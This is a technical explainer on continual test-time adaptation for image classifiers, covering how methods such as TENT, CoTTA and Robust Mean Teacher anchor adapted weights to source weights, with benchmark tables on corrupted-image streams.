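# Anchoring adapted models to their source weights in continual test-time adaptation

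## Continual test-time adaptation and the drift away from the source model

Continual test-time adaptation keeps training a neural network after deployment, using unlabelled inputs whose character keeps changing. In a standard example, a network trained on clear daylight photographs has to cope with rain, then fog, then night. Its accuracy drops if its weights stay frozen. Updating them can recover much of the lost accuracy, but over a long run the network can also end up worse than if it had never been adapted. Many proposed remedies tie the network in some way to its original weights.

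### One batch at a time

The trained network before any adaptation is the source model, and its frozen weights are the source weights, θ₀. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, posed the problem in the form that most later work follows. At step t a batch of unlabelled images xₜ arrives. The model predicts a class for each image with its current weights θₜ, and the benchmark scores those predictions. An unsupervised loss L, meaning one that needs no labels, then supplies a gradient, and the weights take one step down it:

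θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(xₜ; θₜ)

Here α is the learning rate. Each batch is discarded after its update, and the updated model processes the next one. The labelled source data is unavailable (privacy rules or limited bandwidth may prevent it from being shipped with the model), and no signal indicates when the domain changes, for example from rain to fog. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, a preprint survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), gives the update in this form and adds that the weights are never reset.

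Drift is the displacement θₜ − θ₀. Under plain gradient descent, it is the sum of all the steps so far, both helpful and harmful. Drift is therefore not a fault in itself, because the model's gains from gradient steps also come through drift. Researchers call how much a model gains on a new shift its plasticity, and how well it avoids getting worse over a long stream its stability. Both depend on the accumulated drift.

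Most of this literature starts from the entropy minimization loss, which *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for test-time use. For an image to which the model gives class probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over classes c. A two-class prediction of 50/50 has an entropy of 0.69 and one of 99/1 has 0.06, so lowering H makes the model more confident. *Tent* reports that, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy are more often right and heavier corruption goes with higher entropy. The case for minimizing entropy without labels rests on these correlations.

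Entropy minimization is also the simplest case of learning from pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used as training targets when true labels are unavailable. Training toward a target q usually means lowering the cross-entropy −Σ q_c log p_c, where p is the model's prediction. Setting q = p gives the entropy above. Some other methods choose a q that assigns probability 1 to the top class. Others use two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student is updated by gradient steps, and the teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's, supplies the pseudo-labels.

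### Which weights move

TENT changes very few of them. Its targets are the normalization layers, which first standardize each channel of the network's internal features using a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and then rescale the result with a learned scale γ and shift β:

x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

TENT discards the source data's μ and σ and estimates new ones from each incoming batch. It uses gradient descent to update only γ and β, the scale and shift parameters of the normalization layers, which make up less than 1% of the model. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues gave two reasons for this restriction. The weights are the only information about the source data that the deployed system still has, so altering them freely risks losing what the model learned in training. Large nonlinear models are also sensitive, which makes them hard to optimize on a limited stream of unlabelled batches. Their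 ablations supported this choice. Updating all the parameters never beat the unadapted source model, and updating only the last layer improved performance at first but then harmed it.

Updating only the normalization layers can limit how well a model adapts, though. On VisDA-C, where a model trained on renderings of 3D objects has to recognize real photographs, the source model's error was 56.1%. TENT, which has this restriction, cut it to 45.6%, while updating every layer except the final classifier cut it to 39.6%. When the data changes a lot, adjusting only the normalization scales and shifts may not be enough. Wang, Fink and colleagues therefore designed CoTTA to update all the weights, and they say this is safe because the method also restores a few weights to their source values. Normalization-only updating is still common, and *RDumb++* (2026) describes it as standard practice.

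### A model that adapts itself into failure

A model can still degrade when only a few of its weights are updated. Wang, Fink and colleagues ran TENT on CIFAR100-C, a set of small images in 100 classes under 15 kinds of corruption. They presented the corruptions one after another at the highest severity, without resetting the model in between. The table compares TENT's error with that of the frozen source model and that of a version that re-estimates μ and σ on each batch but never changes γ or β.

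| Error on CIFAR100-C (%) | Gaussian noise (1st) | Defocus blur (4th) | Snow (8th) | Brightness (11th) | JPEG (15th) | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 73.0 | 29.3 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| Batch statistics only | 42.1 | 27.6 | 34.9 | 26.5 | 41.2 | 35.4 |
| TENT | 37.2 | 37.9 | 58.4 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 60.9 |

TENT's error climbs from 37.2% to 90.4% over the stream. Harder images cannot explain the climb, because the unadapted model averages 46.4% error and gets 41.2% wrong on the last corruption. TENT also fails on 70% of the brightness images, although brightness is one of the mildest corruptions in the set. The batch statistics row isolates the effect of the gradient steps, because that method is otherwise identical to TENT and accumulates nothing, since it starts afresh with every batch. The gradient steps lower error by about five points on the first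 corruption, but raise it by ten on the fourth and by 49 on the fifteenth.

This is a steep example from one network and one order of corruptions. On the ten-class CIFAR10-C, the same experimenters measured a mean error of 20.7% for TENT, far better than the source model's 43.5% but no better than the 20.4% from batch statistics alone. When they made the stream longer by letting the severity rise and fall gradually, TENT fell behind the source model, with 30.7% error against 24.8%. Stream length seems to matter a good deal. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested TENT on streams of 7.5 million images and found a mean accuracy of 3.9%, compared with 34.1% for the unadapted model.

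The model drifts through a feedback loop. Suppose that noise makes it mistake some dogs for cats. Lowering the entropy raises its confidence in "cat" for those images, since the loss uses no labels that could correct the mistake. The model uses the same weights for every image, so it predicts "cat" more often and more confidently on the next batch, and the next update strengthens the bias. Severe shifts speed this up by producing more wrong predictions per batch, and Wang, Fink and colleagues warn that after a hard stretch the model may fail to recover even when the images get easier. Monitoring the loss would not reveal the problem, because a model that assigns every image to one class with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

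### Anchors, and what they may protect

An anchor is any mechanism that counteracts the accumulated effect of gradient steps by keeping the adapted model's weights, or its training targets, dependent on the source weights during adaptation. One kind uses a teacher model that starts at θ₀ and changes slowly. Another randomly resets individual weights to their source values. A third penalizes changes to the weights that matter most to the predictions, as estimated from squared gradients (Fisher importance). A fourth, weight ensembling, repeatedly averages the adapted weights with the source weights.

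What the pull is supposed to save varies, and it helps to keep the possibilities apart.

Drift can reduce a model's accuracy on data like the source data, which is called forgetting. The direct test is to run the adapted model on clean images again. Maharana and colleagues also use the term for target conditions that the model has already passed through, but they note that most methods aim to preserve source knowledge. The importance of source accuracy depends on the deployment, since a camera that returns to clear daylight every morning needs it but one with a permanently scratched lens may not.

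Adaptation can also cause a loss of generalization, which leaves the model less able to deal with the next shift. A model can fit fog so closely that it handles snow worse, or adapts to it more slowly, than a fresh copy of the source model would. This loss shows up in comparisons on later parts of a stream, but may not show up in tests on clean images.

The last is freedom from collapse, the state in which the model assigns nearly all inputs to a few classes. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, observed collapse by tracking how often an adapting model predicted each of ten chosen classes. The model's predictions were diverse at first, but the diversity dropped abruptly, and in the end the model assigned no image to any of the ten.

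"Collapse" has a second meaning in this literature. Press and colleagues apply it to any model whose accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. Lim and colleagues define collapse as predicting only a few classes, but they shade their results tables by the accuracy rule. The two criteria can disagree. In one test by Press and colleagues, an adapted vision transformer scored 38.5% and its unadapted version scored 42.0%, so the adapted model counted as collapsed. But the test had 1,000 equally frequent classes, so a model must predict at least 385 of them to reach 38.5% accuracy. The adapted model was worse than its source but had not collapsed to a few classes. Low accuracy alone also doesn't show which of the three losses has occurred. TENT's 90.4% error on CIFAR100-C could result from any of them.

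### Remedies that are not anchors

Several other devices also slow the damage, and published methods often combine them with an anchor.

Filtering leaves unreliable samples out of the update. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes how EATA updates only on samples whose entropy is below a fixed threshold. EATA also skips samples that resemble those it has already processed. Such a filter improves each update on average, but it doesn't move the weights back toward θ₀, so errors from the unreliable samples it misses still accumulate. A variant of EATA called ETA keeps the filter and drops the penalty on moving away from the source weights. On the hardest of the long streams described below, Press and colleagues measured ETA's accuracy at 0.23%, and Lim and colleagues measured it at 0.32% in their own runs, compared with 1.3 to 1.5% for the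 unadapted model.

Replay methods store some incoming images and train on them again. Maharana and colleagues describe one method that keeps a buffer of low-entropy samples and another that keeps a memory balanced across the predicted classes. Both stabilize the gradient by changing the data used to compute it, without involving the source weights.

A full reset sets all adapted weights back to θ₀ at once. RDumb, the baseline of Press and colleagues, does so every 1,000 steps, or every 64,000 images at their batch size. The model drifts freely between resets, and each reset discards everything the model has learned since the last one. The full reset is a useful baseline because it is simple, and an anchoring method should outperform it to justify its use.

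### The test streams

Nearly all the evidence comes from artificially corrupted photographs. CIFAR10-C, CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C apply 15 corruptions (noise, blur, weather effects, compression and so on) to the original datasets' test or validation images, at five levels of severity. The usual continual stream runs through all 15 at the highest severity, switching abruptly from one to the next. ImageNet-C streams contain either 5,000 or 50,000 images per corruption, depending on the paper.

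The repeated-visit version that Lim and colleagues use includes only the four ImageNet-C corruptions on which the source model scores below 10%: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and contrast. Each contributes 5,000 images, and the stream cycles through all four corruptions 20 times. A frozen model scores the same on every visit, so a difference between the adapted model's scores on the first and last visits reflects the lasting effect of adaptation.

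Press and colleagues built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) because they found the existing streams too short and too uneven. ETA, for example, looked stable on the standard ImageNet-C stream, at 43.8% accuracy, but proved unstable on CCC. Each CCC image carries two corruptions, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and one corruption fades out along the stream while the other grows. To hold the difficulty constant, Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of a pretrained ResNet-50 image network on 5,000 images under every combination of corruptions and severities, then chose a path along which its accuracy stays near a target. A decline along the stream therefore suggests that the adapting model has become worse, not that the images have become harder. CCC has three difficulty levels, Easy, Medium and Hard, each with nine streams that combine three speeds of change with three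 orders of corruptions. A stream of 7.5 million images gives roughly 117,000 updates at a batch size of 64.

| Stream | Images in one run | Source model | Its accuracy without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 150,000 | WideResNet-28 | 56.5% |
| CIFAR100-C | 150,000 | ResNeXt-29 | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-C | 75,000 or 750,000 | ResNet-50 | about 18% |
| ImageNet-C, four corruptions, 20 visits | 400,000 | ResNet-50 | 3.1% |
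| CCC-Easy | 7.5 million | ResNet-50 | 33.9% |
| CCC-Medium | 7.5 million | ResNet-50 | 16.9% |
| CCC-Hard | 7.5 million | ResNet-50 | 1.3% |

The CCC figures come from Lim and colleagues. Press and colleagues had measured 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5%, close enough that either set can be used. The choice of network affects the scores far more. A vision transformer, ViT-B-16, scores 54.9%, 41.7% and 14.8% on the three levels before any adaptation, so "Hard" describes the stream's difficulty for a ResNet-50. Stream length also varies. *RDumb++* uses CCC-Medium with one million images per stream, which gives drift much less time to build up than the original 7.5 million.

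## Pseudo-labels from an averaged teacher and averaged augmentations

Taking the training targets from a slowly changing teacher lengthens the feedback loop seen in TENT, because new mistakes take longer to affect the targets. The teacher starts as an exact copy of the source model, but it is less clear whether it anchors the adapted model to the source weights over a long stream.

### The mean teacher

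Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola introduced the mean teacher in 2017 for semi-supervised learning, where a network trains on some labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They found that averaging the student's weights over many training steps gives a more accurate network than the student's final weights do, so the averaged network, called the teacher, can supply targets for the unlabelled examples. Wang and colleagues applied the idea to continual test-time adaptation with CoTTA in 2022. At test time there are no labels to keep correcting the student, as there are throughout semi-supervised training, so the student and teacher learn only from each other.

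Both networks start at θ₀. On each batch the teacher, with weights θ′ₜ, predicts class probabilities q, and the student, with weights θₜ, predicts p. The student takes a gradient step to lower the cross-entropy −Σ q_c log p_c, and the teacher then moves a little way toward the updated student:

θ′ₜ₊₁ = α θ′ₜ + (1 − α) θₜ₊₁

CoTTA uses the teacher's full probabilities as targets, not just its top class, and the teacher also makes the predictions scored on the benchmark. The momentum α is slightly below 1. At α = 0.999, a step that moves the student moves the teacher only a thousandth as far, so one bad batch does little immediate harm.

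Averaging removes only some kinds of error. Batch noise that pushes the student one way now and the opposite way later largely cancels in the teacher. But a bias that points the same way in batch after batch, like the growing preference for "cat" in the earlier example, still reaches the teacher after a delay.

### Averaging over augmented views

To improve the pseudo-labels further, CoTTA runs the teacher on 32 randomly altered versions of an image and averages the predictions. The alterations combine colour changes, small geometric distortions, blur, horizontal flips and added noise. On a badly corrupted image, the teacher may get one version wrong and another right, so the average tends to be more reliable than a single prediction.

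CoTTA does this only for images that seem far from the source data. The frozen source model also processes each image, and its confidence determines which label the student trains on:

- At or above a threshold, the label is the teacher's prediction on the original image.
- Below the threshold, the label is the teacher's average over the 32 altered versions.

Wang and colleagues treat low source confidence as a sign of a large shift. They call the confidence threshold critical because augmenting confident images sometimes made the model worse. This is probably because blur and noise make an easy image harder to classify. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 95% on a photo of a cat, but an average of 60% over the altered versions. Training the student toward 60% makes it less confident in a correct prediction.

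This gate gives the frozen source model θ₀ a permanent but small role in CoTTA. Both kinds of label come from the teacher, and CoTTA doesn't use the class that θ₀ predicts, so the gate cannot correct a teacher that has learned to mistake dogs for cats.

### How long the source weights last in the teacher

Substituting the teacher's update into itself repeatedly shows what its weights consist of after t steps:

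θ′ₜ = αᵗ θ₀ + (1 − α) Σ αᵗ⁻ˢ θₛ, summed over s = 1 to t

The source weights' direct share is αᵗ, which halves every 693 steps at α = 0.999. CoTTA probably uses this value. In *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022) say that they keep CoTTA's hyperparameters, and their default results match those they list for 0.999.

With 64 images per batch, the shorter ImageNet-C stream of 75,000 images takes about 1,170 steps, and 31% of the teacher still comes directly from θ₀ at the end. That share is below 0.001% after the 750,000-image version and around 10⁻⁵¹ after a full CCC stream. Because the share shrinks once per update, it falls faster per image with smaller batches, halving every 44,000 images at a batch size of 64 and every 7,000 at a batch size of 10.

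A vanishing direct share doesn't by itself mean that the teacher has gone anywhere, because the student's weights also started at θ₀. Subtracting θ₀ from both sides gives the teacher's drift:

θ′ₜ − θ₀ = (1 − α) Σ αᵗ⁻ˢ (θₛ − θ₀)

The teacher's drift is a weighted average of the student's past drifts. The teacher therefore stays near θ₀ if the student does. If the student moves away at a steady rate, the teacher eventually moves at the same rate, α/(1 − α) = 999 steps behind. That delay is most of the length of a short ImageNet-C run but less than 1% of a CCC run.

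The teacher also restrains the student to some extent, since the loss penalizes the student for departing from the teacher's predictions. But the loss compares the two networks only with each other, so its gradient is zero wherever their predictions match, however far both have moved from θ₀. If both call every dog a cat with equal confidence, the loss does not correct them. The teacher keeps the student near θ₀ for roughly the first thousand steps, but after that it only slows the drift and does not limit how far it goes.

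Long runs support this. In *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023) ran CoTTA on ImageNet-C with 50,000 images per corruption and inserted the clean validation images after each corruption. CoTTA's error on the clean images rose steadily over the sequence. They used the complete method, so the model forgot even with random restoration supplementing the averaged teacher.

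### What each average contributes

Wang and colleagues added CoTTA's parts one at a time on the standard CIFAR10-C stream. The table leaves out the last part, random restoration. The table also includes a version of TENT that resets to θ₀ whenever the corruption changes, which requires information that would not be available in deployment.

| Error on CIFAR10-C (%) | Gaussian noise (1st) | Impulse noise (3rd) | Brightness (11th) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (15th) | Mean of all 15 |
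|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics only | 28.1 | 36.3 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
| TENT | 24.8 | 28.6 | 12.2 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| TENT, reset at each new corruption | 24.8 | 33.0 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 24.2 | 18.6 |
| Averaged teacher | 27.2 | 30.8 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| Averaged teacher and augmentations | 24.5 | 26.0 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 17.4 |

The teacher lowers the mean error from TENT's 20.7% to 18.3%, and the augmented views lower it further to 17.4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the averaged predictions are more accurate than direct ones. However, TENT updates only the normalization parameters, while the method with the teacher updates every weight, so some of the first 2.4-point drop may come from updating more weights.

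They also conclude that errors still accumulate, citing contrast, where the version with both averages has an error rate of 13.6% and TENT with resetting has 12.1%. The damage is clearer in comparison with the batch-statistics model, which takes no gradient steps and does a full point better on brightness and contrast. Yet on the last three corruptions, the version with both averages is better by 4.0, 5.0 and 8.6 points, so it doesn't decline steadily as TENT did on CIFAR100-C. Adaptation seems to keep helping on the harder corruptions and to hurt slightly on mild ones, but a single order of corruptions can't separate the effect of a corruption's type from that of its place in the stream.

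Döbler and colleagues also tested a mean teacher alone, with the plain cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR100-C its error was 32.1%, compared with 60.9% for TENT and 32.5% for complete CoTTA, so the teacher accounts for essentially all of CoTTA's advantage over TENT on that stream. On ImageNet-C the teacher alone did worse than TENT, with 65.9% error against 62.6%. This fits the idea that a slow teacher reduces accuracy on a short stream where faster learning has not yet done any damage.

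### Robust Mean Teacher

Robust Mean Teacher, the method that Döbler and colleagues built on this base, changes the loss and adds a fixed reference to the source data. The new loss is the symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a second term with the roles of student and teacher swapped:

L = −Σ q_c log p_c − Σ p_c log q_c

They argue from the gradient of the plain cross-entropy with respect to the student's probability p. With two classes and a teacher probability q, this gradient is (p − q)/(p − p²). If the student gives a class 99% and the teacher 60%, it is about 39. If the student gives 60% and the teacher 99%, it is about −1.6. The student's confidence would therefore fall toward an uncertain teacher's far faster than it would rise toward a confident teacher's. When both give the same probability, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing, even from an image that both classify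 correctly but with too little confidence.

The complaint about imbalance is weaker than it looks because the network computes p from a raw score. Carrying the gradient back to that score multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), leaving p − q, which has a magnitude of 0.39 in both cases.

The complaint about agreement is better founded. The added term contributes log(1/q − 1) to the gradient with respect to p. This is negative whenever q exceeds one half, so a student that agrees with its teacher keeps growing more confident. In the two-class case with p = q, the term equals the gradient of TENT's entropy loss. The symmetric loss thus brings back some entropy minimization, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the student's own. This also reintroduces the push toward confidence that drives TENT's feedback loop. Even so, the symmetric loss helped on all five benchmarks (the three corruption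 sets and two collections of artwork, clipart and similar images) and cut the mean error from 43.7% to 41.8%.

The fixed reference is a set of source prototypes, one per class. Before deployment, Döbler and colleagues run the source model over its training data and average the internal features of each class to get its prototype. During adaptation, the method finds the prototype nearest to each test image's features. A contrastive loss then pulls the features of the image and of an augmented copy toward that prototype and pushes them away from the features of other images.

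The prototypes stay fixed throughout adaptation, so unlike the teacher, they are a constant anchor. But the student's current features determine which prototype is nearest. If drift has moved a dog image's features closest to the cat prototype, the loss pulls them even closer to it.

Adding the student's raw scores to the teacher's for the final prediction lowered the mean error on the five benchmarks from 41.5% to 40.2%, presumably because the student reacts to a new shift sooner. Two more complex additions each helped less. The contrastive loss lowered the error to 39.5%, and a warm-up, which trains the student and teacher on 50,000 source images before deployment, lowered it to 38.7%. Robust Mean Teacher reached 14.5%, 29.0% and 59.8% error on CIFAR10-C, CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C, against CoTTA's 16.2%, 32.5% and 62.7%. Döbler and colleagues call this version source-free because it stores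 no source images on the device, but it needs them beforehand for the prototypes and the warm-up.

Teachers seem to do best when a stream starts with easy images, although nobody can choose the order in deployment. Döbler and colleagues sorted the ImageNet-C corruptions by how badly the source model handled them. With the symmetric loss, a mean teacher had 63.5% error when the hardest corruptions came first and 51.5% when the easiest came first, on the same images. TENT's error changed by only 2.6 points. Early in an easy-to-hard stream, the pseudo-labels are mostly right, so when the hard images arrive, the teacher is an average of student weights learned from good targets.

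### Where the teacher methods fail

Marsden and colleagues tested CoTTA and Robust Mean Teacher on several networks, with five runs each. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-D109 mixes photographs with clipart, infographics, paintings and sketches.

| Error (%) | Network | Unadapted | TENT | CoTTA | Robust Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
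| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 62.6 | 63.1 | 59.9 |
| ImageNet-C | Swin-B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 59.3 | 52.6 |
| ImageNet-C | ViT-B-16 | 60.2 | 54.5 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet-R | ViT-B-16 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ViT-B-16 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 95.5 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-D109 | ViT-B-16 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 73.4 | 74.2 |

On ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, both teacher methods do worse than the unadapted model on all four datasets. On ImageNet-C, the standard deviation across runs was 13.3 points for CoTTA and 12.0 for Robust Mean Teacher, compared with about one point on Swin-B, so their averages of 77.0% and 72.9% may not represent a typical run. For anyone deploying a model, this unpredictability is arguably as bad as the averages.

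CoTTA already did worse than the unadapted network on the first corruption, Gaussian noise, averaging 72.7% error against 65.8%. That corruption has 5,000 images, or 78 steps at 64 images per batch. At α = 0.999, the source weights' direct share of the teacher is still above 92% after those steps. So a large share of θ₀ in the teacher's weights does not guarantee that the network still works like the source model.

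Both methods improved Swin-B, another transformer, on ImageNet-C, so the failure isn't general to transformers. Wang and colleagues also ran CoTTA on Segformer-B5, a transformer that labels every pixel of a street scene, over ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow. CoTTA raised the mean overlap between predicted and true regions from 56.7% to 58.6%, with almost no decline between the first round and the last.

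Updating every weight cannot be the whole explanation either, because AdaContrast also does this and had 57.0% error on ViT-B-16 with ImageNet-C. Marsden and colleagues suspect a lack of diversity in the predictions. The methods that favour or store varied samples stayed stable on all the networks tested, and so did TENT once they weighted its loss toward varied predictions. They did not try the same change on CoTTA, so the cause is still uncertain.

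Small batches expose another weakness. Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023), in *AR-TTA*, tested CoTTA on batches of ten images, and it fell below the unadapted model on four of five streams. Comparing it with batch statistics alone separates two causes:

| Accuracy at batch size 10 (%) | Unadapted | Batch statistics only | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 56.5 | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.1 | 26.9 | 15.5 |
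| CIFAR10.1 (nearly the same as the source data) | 88.3 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| CLAD-C (real driving images) | 81.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| SHIFT-C (simulated driving) | 93.5 | 85.1 | 77.4 |

On CIFAR10.1 and CLAD-C, accuracy drops because means and standard deviations are estimated on only ten images, and CoTTA's updates recover a little of the loss. On ImageNet-C and SHIFT-C, the updates themselves lower accuracy. SHIFT-C has 380,667 images, which takes about 38,000 steps at this batch size. By then, θ₀'s direct share in the teacher is effectively zero.

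AR-TTA, the method of Sójka and colleagues, keeps the mean teacher but blends the source model's normalization statistics with those of the current batch. It also mixes test images with 2,000 stored, labelled source images. It reached 32.0% on ImageNet-C and 94.8% on SHIFT-C. Without the stored images it reached 30.0% and 92.4%, so most of the improvement over CoTTA doesn't depend on labelled data.

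### What a teacher costs to run

CoTTA keeps three full networks in memory: the student, the teacher and the frozen source model. Marsden and colleagues counted the passes needed to adapt a ResNet-50 to the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R. TENT took 30,000 forward and 30,000 backward passes. CoTTA took 90,000 forward and 30,000 backward passes, and Robust Mean Teacher took 90,000 forward and 60,000 backward. Each backward pass also takes more computation in the teacher methods, because they compute gradients for every weight, while TENT computes them for 0.21% of the weights.

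The count for CoTTA includes three forward passes per image, one for each of its three networks, so it leaves out the augmented views. Döbler and colleagues report that these views require up to 32 more passes per image. The total would exceed a million passes if every image fell below the confidence threshold. Despite the extra computation, CoTTA ended with the same error as TENT on this dataset, 57.4%, while Robust Mean Teacher reached 55.9%.

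### A teacher with variable momentum

A fixed α has to suit every shift in the stream. Döbler and colleagues varied α for the version of Robust Mean Teacher that also trains on source images during adaptation. On ImageNet-C, the error was 64.1% at 0.99, 57.9% at 0.999 and 60.9% at 0.9999. The direct weight of θ₀ in the teacher halves every 69 steps at 0.99, but takes almost 7,000 steps to halve at 0.9999, longer than the whole stream. The error varied less on CIFAR10-C, staying between 13.8% and 15.5% over the same range of α.

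Roy, Moulick and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, ran a similar test at the highest and lowest severities. High momentum helped on severe corruptions and made almost no difference on mild ones, and the best value varied between corruption types. Their method, DMSE, therefore sets the momentum anew for each batch from e, the average entropy of the student's predictions:

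α = min(α_min + β e, 1)

Here α_min is the lowest momentum allowed and β is a scaling factor. When the student's predictions are uncertain, the teacher barely changes, and at α = 1 it stops changing. DMSE also resets the teacher to θ₀ whenever e falls below a set minimum, which Roy and colleagues take as a sign of overconfidence. Unlike plain averaging, this reset can return the teacher to its source weights at any point in the stream.

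DMSE also needs no source data, because it takes its class prototypes from the weights of the source model's final layer. But it then updates the prototypes with test images that have confident predictions, so they lack the permanence that made the prototypes in Robust Mean Teacher useful as an anchor.

Roy and colleagues report that DMSE outperforms existing methods, including some that use source data, but its momentum rule has a weakness. Entropy falls as a model collapses, so α falls too, and the teacher copies the student fastest just as the student is going wrong. The method then depends on the reset coming in time. If the threshold is too low, the teacher absorbs the errors before the reset, and if it is too high, easy images trigger needless resets. Those resets may do little harm, since the source model tends to handle easy images well already.

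## Restoring some weights to their source values

CoTTA's second anchor acts on the student. After every update, CoTTA resets a few randomly chosen student weights to their values in θ₀. Unlike the source weights' direct share of the averaged teacher, this pull does not fade as the stream gets longer, because each weight has the same chance of being reset at every step.

### One step of random restoration

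Wang and colleagues call the procedure stochastic restoration. Let W be the student's weights in one layer after the gradient step, and W₀ the same layer's weights in the source model. CoTTA draws a mask M of the same shape as W, in which each entry is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It then computes

W ← M ⊙ W₀ + (1 − M) ⊙ W

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A weight whose mask entry is 1 takes its source value, and the others keep their adapted values. Here is one step for a layer with only four weights:

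| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Fourth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source value | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| After the gradient step | 0.56 | −0.26 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After restoration | 0.56 | −0.26 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The third weight loses its drift of 0.03. The fourth has moved three times as far but keeps all of its drift, because the mask does not depend on how far a weight has moved or whether the move helped.

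Wang and colleagues set p to 0.01, so a step that restores any of four given weights is unusual, with a probability of about 4%. In a network of ten million weights, though, about 100,000 return to their source values at every step. (Wang and colleagues give 0.01 for all their experiments, but a later paper that reuses their settings lists 0.001 for ImageNet-C.)

CoTTA restores some of the student's weights after the teacher has averaged in the student's new weights. A restored value therefore first reaches the teacher one step later, through the slow average, so no single restoration abruptly changes the teacher's predictions, which are the predictions scored in the benchmark. Restoration adds no passes through the network, but it requires a stored copy of θ₀, which CoTTA already keeps for its confidence gate.

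### Dropout applied to the drift

Wang and colleagues describe restoration as a special form of dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen parts of a network to zero at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Subtracting W₀ from both sides of the update makes the likeness clear:

W − W₀ ← (1 − M) ⊙ (W − W₀)

Restoration sets random entries of the drift to zero. A change is therefore unlikely to last if it depends on thousands of weights all keeping their exact adapted values, but it can survive if it tolerates losing a few of them. Dropout has a similar effect, but it removes a part for only one step, whereas a restored weight loses its drift until later gradient steps rebuild it.

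Wang and colleagues say that CoTTA can safely adapt every weight because restoration keeps the model from collapsing, but their ablation gives this claim little support. Without restoration, CoTTA still updates every weight, yet it did much better than TENT on CIFAR10-C, and on CIFAR100-C a mean teacher alone did about as well as complete CoTTA. So the averaged teacher seems to be enough to prevent collapse on streams of 150,000 images. Restoration doesn't guarantee stability either, given complete CoTTA's failures on ViT-B-16. The claim may hold better on longer streams, where the teacher's starting weights no longer limit its drift.

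### What restoration adds along the stream

Restoration does improve accuracy, and the timing of the improvement is informative. The table completes the CIFAR10-C ablation from the previous section.

| Error on CIFAR10-C (%) | Shot noise (2nd) | Impulse noise (3rd) | Glass blur (5th) | Brightness (11th) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (15th) | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics only | 26.1 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
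| CoTTA without restoration | 21.0 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 17.4 |
| Complete CoTTA | 21.3 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |

Restoration cuts the mean error from 17.4% to 16.2%. It slightly raises the error on the second and third corruptions and lowers it on all twelve that follow. The benefit averages less than 0.1 points over the first five corruptions and 1.8 over the remaining ten. The student's early changes seem to be mostly useful, so undoing some of them does slight harm, while restoration helps more later because there are more accumulated mistakes to undo.

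Complete CoTTA also beats the batch-statistics model on all 15 corruptions, including brightness and contrast, where the version without restoration fell behind.

Among hard corruptions, the gain from restoration is only 0.3 points for glass blur, which comes fifth, but 1.5 for elastic distortion and 1.4 for JPEG compression, which come near the end. This is evidence that the larger late gains aren't simply due to restoration suiting those corruption types, though the test never varied the order.

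The early increase in error from restoration is less certain than the later decrease. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation*, Brahma and Rai (2022) reran complete CoTTA on the same stream and measured 25.95% error on impulse noise, where Wang and colleagues had measured 26.6% with restoration and 26.0% without it. A rerun can therefore change the error by as much as restoration appeared to raise it. Most of the gains on later corruptions, which reach 3.0 points on contrast, are too large to be explained by this variation.

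### Ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow

Wang and colleagues designed the street-scene test from the previous section partly to measure forgetting. The model, Segformer-B5, was trained on the Cityscapes dataset, and each of the ten rounds showed it 400 images of each condition. The score is mean IoU (intersection over union). The IoU for a class, such as road or car, is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, and mean IoU is the average over all classes.

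CoTTA scored 58.6% over all ten rounds, compared with 56.7% for the unadapted model and 52.3% for TENT. TENT matched the unadapted model in the first round, averaging 56.7% over the four conditions, but fell to 47.8% by the tenth. Its score on night scenes fell from 40.2% to 29.8%. CoTTA's average stayed within a tenth of a point of 58.6% in every round that Wang and colleagues tabulate.

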